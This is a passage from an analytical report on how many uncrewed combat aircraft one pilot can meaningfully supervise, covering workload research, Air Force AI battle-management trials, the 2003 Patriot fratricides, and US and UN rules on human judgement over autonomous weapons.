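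*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, suggests a possible reason people missed the errors that the explanations exposed. In a similar task, participants seemed to examine the additional information more closely when the system gave no recommendation. People who already have a recommendation may read the reasoning for reassurance instead of testing it. But removing the recommendation is not an obvious fix, because the information improved decisions in that experiment only when a recommendation came with it.

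Other research is more favourable to explanations. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, includes work in which they increased both correct rejections and correct acceptances. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that explanations typically improve how people use advice, but that some studies found no benefit or a harmful bias towards agreeing. The outcome probably depends on whether the explanation makes the error stand out and how long people have to look. The students had up to 25 seconds per decision and were not flying an aircraft. Even with the explanations, their correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average, longer than the French aircrew were allowed for each target.

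## How many aircraft one person can supervise

Before training, the French aircrew took nearly eight seconds to judge one proposal from a drone. At that speed, a pilot who did nothing else could judge about seven a minute. How many aircraft this allows depends on how often each one needs a decision, which is why Search's estimates range from one drone to hundreds. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to find a formula for the number of vehicles one person can supervise, first for ground robots and later for drones and cruise missiles. Most of their experiments are old and used simulated vehicles much less capable than a CCA, so the numbers of vehicles are mainly of historical interest, but the reasoning about a person's time is still useful.

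### Interaction time and neglect time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from interaction time and neglect time. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with one robot. Neglect time is how long the robot can then work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level.

Fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

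A robot that needs 10 seconds of attention and then works alone for 40 seconds (its neglect time) takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so one person can run five. A car has almost no neglect time, so nobody can drive two at once.

Much of the interaction is mental. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the order. The first two take longer when there are more robots. An interaction time measured with two robots will therefore be too short for ten, and the formula will overestimate how many robots one person can manage.

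In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having groups of eight people race for prizes to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number in motion. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, a second type bounced off and carried on, and a third planned a way around.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
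|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way around | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Olsen and Wood calculated the effort per interaction from these results and found that it did not differ significantly between the three types of robot. The smarter robots had a higher fan-out because they kept going for longer after each order. In another race, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89 because they reached the next obstacle sooner. A fan-out measured with slow drones over an empty range is therefore likely to overestimate how many jets one person can supervise in combat.

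### Time spent waiting for the operator

The formula assumes that the operator starts helping a robot the moment it needs help. In practice, the operator may be busy with another robot or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both delays to the interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

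With no waiting, this formula gives the same answer as the original. Take an aircraft that needs an 8-second check and can then fly alone for 82 seconds. Its fan-out is 82 / 8 + 1, or 11.25. Suppose it also waits an average of 4 seconds while the pilot deals with another aircraft, and 10 seconds because the pilot hasn't noticed that it needs attention. The fan-out then falls to 82 / (8 + 4 + 10) + 1, or 4.7.

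To measure delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. In the harder session, the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display, when the calculation included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. Most of the waiting came from problems that the operator had not noticed (63% of it in the easier session and 72% in the harder one). Typically, the operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threatened area.

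One of the four displays warned of busy periods and suggested ways to spread the work, but its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. On the most automated display, the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. This removed much of the work, yet the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) still fell by 36% because operators failed to notice other problems.

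Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. The correction is also crude. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator was idle, but the formula adds that idle time to working time. They present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. The more useful finding for CCA is probably that the longest delays occurred while the operator was idle. Utilisation is low at such moments, so low utilisation doesn't show that a pilot is keeping up.

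### Sixteen Tomahawks and the 70% figure

A common rule of thumb is that performance suffers once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain. In it, 42 US Navy personnel supervised simulated Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that an operator can redirect in flight. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the set-up. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, and the other had a table for deciding which missile to send to a new target. Operators also received questions from superiors by chat, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed.

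In one study, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and those with 16 performed significantly worse on three measures. The researchers compared this with air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft perform worse than those handling 10 or 11. They proposed 70% utilisation as the threshold for a significant decline in performance and suggested that it might hold for other systems. Cummings and Mitchell cite two further studies in support of the threshold.

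The threshold is approximate, because an experiment with three loads can't show where between 12 and 16 missiles performance started to fall. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 students with the same numbers of missiles and could not confirm the earlier estimates of how many a person can handle. Students may behave differently from Navy personnel, and fighter pilots may differ from both, which is a reason not to apply either group's limit to pilots. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found in an experiment with 74 people that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. This supports the general idea that busier operators perform worse, but it doesn't show that there is a threshold at 70%.

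The task an operator is busy with also matters. In urgent situations, many of the Navy personnel answered chat questions before redirecting missiles, although trainers had repeatedly told them that chat was the least important task. Cummings found that people who were still answering ten seconds after an alert had lower overall scores, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and she had not planned the analysis in advance. A pilot could make the same mistake with the radio. A utilisation figure would hide it, because an operator who answers chat while a missile needs a new target is fully occupied.

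### A time budget for four aircraft

If a pilot supervises four CCA and each needs an 8-second check every 90 seconds, the checks take 32 of every 90 seconds, or 36% of the pilot's time. If each aircraft needs a check every 45 seconds, the checks take 71%, which leaves 29% for flying the jet, answering the radio and looking for enemies.

The table shows how many aircraft the pilot could supervise under different assumptions. The last column uses an illustrative figure of 40% for the share of the pilot's time spent flying and fighting.

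| Each aircraft needs a check every | Share of time for four aircraft | Most aircraft, pilot busy 100% | Most aircraft, pilot busy up to 70% | Same, with 40% spent on the pilot's own jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 36% | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| 45 seconds | 71% | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The 100% column is the original fan-out, rounded down. It assumes the pilot spends all their time checking drones. The last column is closer to the job of an F-22 pilot. By this estimate, the Air Force's plan for two CCA per fighter works if each aircraft needs a check every 90 seconds, but not if it needs one every 45 seconds.

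Simple queueing theory explains why delays become a problem well before utilisation reaches 100%. If requests arrive at random and each takes eight seconds, the average wait before the pilot starts on one is 8 × u / (2 × (1 − u)) seconds, where u is utilisation. The wait is 2.2 seconds at 36% and 9.8 seconds at 71%, so doubling the work more than quadruples the wait. With four aircraft, the waits would be somewhat shorter because the formula assumes many independent sources, but they would still rise steeply.

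### Requests that arrive together

If four aircraft each make one request in a 90-second period, and the pilot takes eight seconds to answer each request, the pilot's utilisation is 36% whether the requests are evenly spaced or simultaneous. The timing does affect how long the aircraft wait. If the requests come 22.5 seconds apart, the pilot answers each one after eight seconds. If all four come at once, the answers come after 8, 16, 24 and 32 seconds.

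Suppose an attack allows only ten seconds for a decision. If all four requests arrive together, the pilot answers the first in time and misses the other three. Under veto, those three attacks go ahead on targets that nobody has checked. To answer all four in time, the pilot would have to average 2.5 seconds on each, about a third of the time the French aircrew took.

The requests don't have to be simultaneous to cause this. An 8-second check fits into a ten-second limit only if the pilot starts within two seconds, so a request that arrives less than six seconds after another is already too late. If each of the four aircraft sends one request at a random moment in every 90 seconds, roughly one request in five will follow another that closely. With one request from each aircraft every 45 seconds, it is about one in three. (Both figures ignore longer queues.)

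Average utilisation over a whole mission can be low even when requests arrive too close together for the pilot to answer in time. In a hypothetical 30-minute mission, twelve requests arrive in three bursts of four, and each takes eight seconds to answer. The pilot spends 96 of 1,800 seconds answering them, a utilisation of about 5%, but meets the ten-second limit only for the first request in each burst and misses it for the other nine. In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis therefore varied both utilisation and the spacing of work and breaks when they studied performance in an air traffic control task.

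Bursts are likely in air combat because aircraft in the same formation tend to detect the same enemies at about the same time. Drones also interfere with each other. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* reports that participants found three drones relatively manageable but had more difficulty with more than six. The researchers attribute this mainly to interactions between aircraft, which they describe as growing exponentially. The number of pairs grows more slowly than that but still fast, from three pairs with three aircraft to 15 with six.

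Their remedy was to group the drones into teams, so that the operator managed teams instead of individual aircraft. This reduces the number of requests and suits tasks such as dividing up a search area. In an attack, however, one approval may cover several aircraft and targets. Another remedy is to spread the requests out over time, but an enemy's movements may leave little choice about when to shoot.

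### More aircraft or more time for each decision

Suppose better software lets each aircraft go 180 seconds between checks instead of 90. The fan-out doubles, from 11.25 to 22.5. Each check still takes eight seconds, and the pilot has the same information and the same chance of catching a wrong target. If the air force then doubles the number of aircraft, the pilot is as busy as before and gives each aircraft half as much attention.

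Halving the time per check would also double the fan-out. The formula gives the same result whether the checks are shorter because the display has improved or because the pilot has stopped looking properly.

Even useful interventions can lower fan-out. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, people often saw a dead end before the robot reached it and redirected the robot early. This shortened the time that robots ran on a single order, which tends to reduce fan-out, even though the human was there to spot dead ends. Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If the measure is progress towards a target, a drone flying quickly towards the wrong target appears to need no attention.

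The same ambiguity affects experiments that only count vehicles. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones efficiently, but the operator only had to monitor whether the aircraft were working properly. The researchers needed a second study to find out how many drones one person could manage while also running the mission and the sensors. Carretta, Warfield and Patzek of the Air Force Research Laboratory gave people 4, 8 or 16 simulated search munitions, which combine features of a drone and a bomb. People hit the same share of targets regardless of the number of munitions, but they acquired targets less efficiently as the number rose. An air force that looked only at hits could conclude that 16 munitions were as easy to handle as four.

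The 2025 simulator experiments with CCA don't settle the question for fighter pilots either, because both kept the number of aircraft at four.

More autonomy can still improve command if the pilot keeps the time it saves. With four aircraft that each need a check every 180 seconds, the pilot could spend 16 seconds on each check and be busy only 36% of the time. That would allow a second look at the target or at the raw sensor data. An air force can use better software to assign more aircraft to each pilot or to give pilots more time for each decision, but fan-out measures only the number of aircraft.

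### AI advice for battle managers

A battle manager at a console supervises many aircraft at once, usually crewed ones, and decides which should attack which target. The US Air Force has tested AI advice for this job since April 2025 in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) describes quicker and better decisions in the first sprint but gives no figures, though the next two sprints produced some.

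In the second, in July 2025, the software had to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The department says the software was as accurate as humans. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

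Estimates of the gain in speed from AI differ widely. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, gives a factor of 16, while Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general, Robert Claude, who put it at about 400. The two figures may measure different things. The general also said that, "for the foreseeable future", a human would have to check that the plans were viable.

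The tools produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem, which is too many for a person to check. At eight seconds each, reading them all would take more than 13 hours. Collins reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. A battle manager would presumably look at the first few, so the ranking becomes one of the most important decisions in the process. A manager who picks the best of the top three still makes a real choice, but only after the software has excluded the other 297.

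The third sprint, in September 2025, required complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced them in under a minute, and that 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

The gap is large enough that the software was probably better at this task, but the comparison overstates its advantage by setting the best of several tools against typical human performance. The scenario was also one that Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Col. John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the comparison had caveats. One participant,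 Lt. Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the output was "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. The software's one-minute time excludes the work a crew would need to do on the remaining 20%.

Later experiments have continued to focus on speed and workload. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a related experiment. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that Elizabeth Frost, the research lead for DASH, said after a more recent sprint that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources.

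Going by the figures from the third sprint, a battle manager who approved every plan from the best tool without reading it would get a higher share of sound plans than a crew planning by hand, and get them much sooner. That is a strong argument for using the software, but the figures don't measure what a crew's checking adds. To measure that, the Air Force would have to compare the software alone with the software plus a crew that can reject its plans, and count how many of the unsound 3% the crew catches.

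## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

The best-documented combat record of people supervising an automated weapon comes from Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system. Its crews sit in a control cabin, but their job resembles that of a pilot supervising CCA. Software tracks an object and estimates what it is, and a person approves or stops the shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three aircrew.

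US Army psychologist Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot fires only with an operator's consent in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator vetoes the shot in automatic mode. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, and the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed this guidance after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. By 2002, the guidance made automatic mode the default, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

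### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for a reply from the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which automatically answers a coded radio signal, and got none. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the incident.

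The crew had few other ways to identify the aircraft. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted IFF signal but lacked the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole IFF system, but the inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the air traffic overhead.

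The crew could also have waited. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile.

The British summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was working without its usual links to headquarters, but does not name the firing mode. CSET writes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a wrong identification. That fits the British statement that the crew launched the missile. If this was one of those incidents, the system needed human consent to fire, and the crew gave it.

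### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

This arrangement failed ten days later. On 2 April, Lt. Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that nearby Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

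The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found White's jet instead. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

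The director's intention is uncertain. According to the US Central Command report quoted by NBC News, a command centre had to launch quickly and ordered a battery to "launch status", which sounds more like a decision to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. The accounts omit how long the director had, but Hawley describes ballistic missile engagements as too fast for people to control each step.

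The order to make the launchers ready was a human decision point, since Patriot would not have fired without it. A log would show that order just before the launch. But if Hawley is right, the person who gave it did not know it was a decision to fire, and counting commands or decision points would not reveal that.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at both batteries and the command centre all took the jet for a missile. Most people would trust a missile report more if a second battery also made it, but if the two radars were interfering with each other, both reports had the same cause and the second did not confirm the first.

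### Separating the causes

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | The descent matched very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile | Radar interference produced a track of a missile that did not exist |
| Identification signals | The aircraft's IFF was silent and the battery lacked one set of codes | Not a cause in Hawley's account |
| Communications | The crew had no wide picture of air traffic | The command centre received the reports, but they were wrong |
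| Training | The Army taught crews to fire early and gave them little practice with false alarms | The director may not have known what the order would do |
| Trust in the system | The crew accepted the classification after one check | Three groups of operators accepted the false track |

The British inquiry concluded that a working IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado shooting, and that a better air picture would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the aircraft. A short delay in firing, the only one of the three that depended on the crew, would probably have saved it too. The inquiry also blamed the route, which planners had drawn without considering where the Patriots were. US investigators found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

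Hawley led an Army Research Laboratory team that studied both cases. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he names two main contributors: automation bias and "undisciplined automation", in which engineers automate every function they can and leave people to monitor the result. The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do.

This makes the shootings weaker evidence of automation bias than they might seem. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado checked the IFF and had been trained to fire early. They may have trusted the symbol blindly, or they may have judged that an object that gave no IFF response and was heading straight for them was too dangerous to leave alone. The published record doesn't show which. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, which gave him a stake in the explanation but also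 makes his analysis harder to dismiss as hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, independently reached a similar view. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it called for more operator control. *Machine Failing* casts doubt on whether better crews alone would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the system. These positions are compatible, since the board also wanted better identification and a better shared air picture. Without either improvement, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would still have been guessing, even with more control.

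Human control can also fail when operators distrust the automation. The US Navy gave its crews a larger role in Aegis, a similar system for ships. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. CSET reports that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported that it was military and descending. *Machine Failing* puts much of the blame on displays that made the data hard to read.

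### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Even rare errors by Patriot's software could be dangerous. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, although that was only one for every 20,500 friendly sorties.

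The same numbers show that a missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy. If 1% of the sorties had flown with a silent IFF, there would have been 410 such sorties, compared with nine missiles. The real failure rate is not public, but the board said that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. A crew can discount a silent IFF if other evidence points to a friendly aircraft, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such evidence.

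### Long quiet periods

In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." One busy minute a day is a utilisation of 0.07%. About 60 batteries were on watch for 30 days and there were nine missile attacks, or one for every 200 battery-days of watch.

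Hawley writes that staying alert for rare events is hard and stressful even when nothing happens, and that supervisors gradually lose the skills they would need to take over. Hawley bases both claims on research into automation and on long experience, not on measurements of the 2003 crews.

Loss of skill is a more plausible contributor to the Tornado case than ordinary inattention, which doesn't fit a crew that saw the symbol and reacted within a minute. A crew that rarely has to question a classification gets little practice at it, and after 1991 the Army had cut its Patriot crews' training and experience. Simulators can supply practice, but the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for relying on rote drills. Hawley adds that extreme situations, where people most need to intervene, are the hardest to simulate.

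### What would have warned the Army

Average workload would not have revealed the danger, because it was low for nearly the whole watch. The number of decisions would not have revealed it either, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made one decision to fire, which satisfies a rule requiring human consent. Time per decision would have looked reassuring, since a minute is several times longer than French aircrew took to judge a drone's proposal in the laboratory. But extra time helps only if the crew has useful information to examine or if the information changes while they wait.

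A crew's catch rate in training would have been the most direct warning, if the training included friendly aircraft that the software misidentified. In a drill with 50 hostile missiles and no false alarms, a crew that always fires gets a perfect score. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, quote the Defense Science Board's recommendation that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Testers would need to repeat these scenarios after long, quiet watches, because a fresh crew that expects a trick will probably do better.

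The combat catch rate is unknown. Crews accepted at least two wrong classifications, but the number they rejected is not public.

The Army also had warnings that didn't depend on measuring crews. According to *Machine Failing*, testers found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor taught operators about it. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns. Counting these lock-ons would have given the Army an early estimate of how often its crews would face a false alarm.

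### Changes after the shootings

After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the campaign, but this is little evidence of whether the rule worked, because no more Iraqi missiles came. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so the rule largely removed Patriot from the fight. It was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

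The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to approve each engagement explicitly. This is a clear improvement on leaving launchers in standby, because an order to get ready is no longer also permission to fire. But the setting gives operators no new information about the target. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. Both measures would make crews less likely to face the same ambiguous target.

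Training improved less. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question a classification, but Hawley found that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still changed jobs too soon to become experts. Crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, tested a computer course in judgement. Soldiers reported significant improvement in six of 11 areas, but these were their own ratings, not a measure of how often they caught errors.

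Patriot soldiers worry more about misunderstanding the system than about trusting it too much. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 soldiers to rank eight problems by the harm they could do. Incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, and automation bias ranked second to last. People may underestimate a bias they can't see in themselves, and the soldiers with the most technical knowledge seemed more concerned about it. But the ranking also fits the F/A-18 case, in which misunderstanding one order may have been enough to cause a pilot's death.

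### From a Patriot cabin to a cockpit

A pilot directing collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) also has to fly a jet, which makes boredom less likely but leaves less attention for a doubtful target. The pilot can still lose skill, because even a busy pilot can go months without having to reject a wrong proposal.

CCA sensors also move, so they can observe an aircraft from several directions or from closer range, whereas a Patriot radar observes it from one place. The extra views might show that a supposed missile is a descending jet. This depends on working data links and on software that combines the tracks correctly. Otherwise, more sensors could produce more false tracks or report the same track several times.

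The most important difference is probably the risk of holding fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was about to hit them. A pilot who delays a CCA's shot will often risk only a missed target or the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, and can use the time to see whether the target turns, answers or descends towards a friendly base.

This advantage shrinks when the pilot feels threatened. Two days after the Tornado shooting, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that a US aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile launches. A pilot will have the same reason to fire early when their CCA proposes a shot at something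 that may be attacking their own jet.

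## What rules on human judgement require, and whether workload evidence can show it

When the Patriot crew fired at the Tornado, a person made the decision and the rules allowed it. A regulation that required only human approval would count that engagement as properly controlled. The Pentagon's policy and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons both use the word "judgement", which means more than approval. It is much harder to check whether an operator exercised judgement than whether the operator pressed a button.

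### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The latest public text of the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association has pointed out that the directive does not define "appropriate". The rule is also about design, so a weapon can comply if its operators are able to exercise judgement, whether or not they do so in a particular engagement.

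The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

| Class | Who selects the target | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks an individual target or a specific group | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, though a person can stop it | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, with no further human input after activation | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

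The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and choose when to fire. A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. This helps to separate the two invented authorisations for a missile shot discussed earlier. Firing one missile at the contact now on the screen is semi-autonomous, but firing up to four at anything inside a box that the software classes as hostile is autonomous, because the software selects the targets.

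The directive allows the second kind of weapon, but three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. A weapon that can operate as either kind also needs approval, so an air force can't avoid the review by promising to leave the autonomous mode switched off.

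The exceptions for defence could matter for CCA. A supervised weapon needs no senior review if its targets are "materiel", meaning equipment, and it defends either a crewed platform against sudden or massed attacks or deployed uncrewed vehicles. A CCA that shot down missiles aimed at an F-22 would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter counts as materiel.

The Air Force's statement that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" goes further than the directive, which would allow autonomous use with approval. But the statement is a description of policy in a press release, and the service could withdraw it without any change to the directive. Its scope also depends on what "autonomously" means. If the Air Force uses the directive's definitions, a CCA's software could find the target, identify it and time the shot without breaking the promise, provided that a person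 had selected that target.

### Duties on testing, interfaces and training

The directive is more specific about the requirements that accompany human judgement. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or seek the operator's input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Changes made after the first operational tests require further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. This last requirement matters for CCA, whose mission autonomy can change between flights, but the directive does not specify whether testers must also test the new software with operators.

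Interfaces must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. They must give feedback on the system's status and provide clear ways to switch functions on and off. The Patriot arrangement in which an order to ready the launchers also released a missile would surely not meet these requirements. The armed services must certify that operators have trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and must review the training periodically so that operators understand the limits of the system's autonomy.

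For weapons that go through senior review, the reviewing officials must verify before fielding that the interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgement. The directive does not require this check for semi-autonomous weapons, which rely most on a person's consent. These weapons still need realistic testing and trained operators, but nobody outside the normal purchasing process has to confirm that the consent is meaningful.

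The directive also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomy. There is no matching threshold for the operator. The directive does not mention workload, time per decision or the share of errors that operators catch, so an air force could comply without measuring them.

### Changes in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. It dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, but no updated directive appears to be public.

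The memorandum calls for weapons policy that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", but it does not repeat the phrase about human judgement. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is a weaker standard than consent, because a supervisor who recalled a CCA after its first mistaken shot would have taken corrective action, but too late to protect the people in the target.

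Military doctrine may be moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future foresees a shift from systems where humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and argues that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter does not contradict the official, because it describes a possible future, but it suggests that the Air Force's promise on CCA may not be permanent.

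### The wording in the UN talks

The international talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements of a possible agreement. The group's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), which it has since replaced, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

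"Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says the group's chair asked delegations whether the phrase allows people to sometimes exercise judgement indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says that for 2026 the chair moved the phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. Such a duty would presumably add something to the existing law.

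In August the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that promotes the laws of war, highlighted four measures in the draft giving practical guidance on human judgement. It also highlighted a ban on using such weapons where people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September and adopted its report by consensus on the final day.

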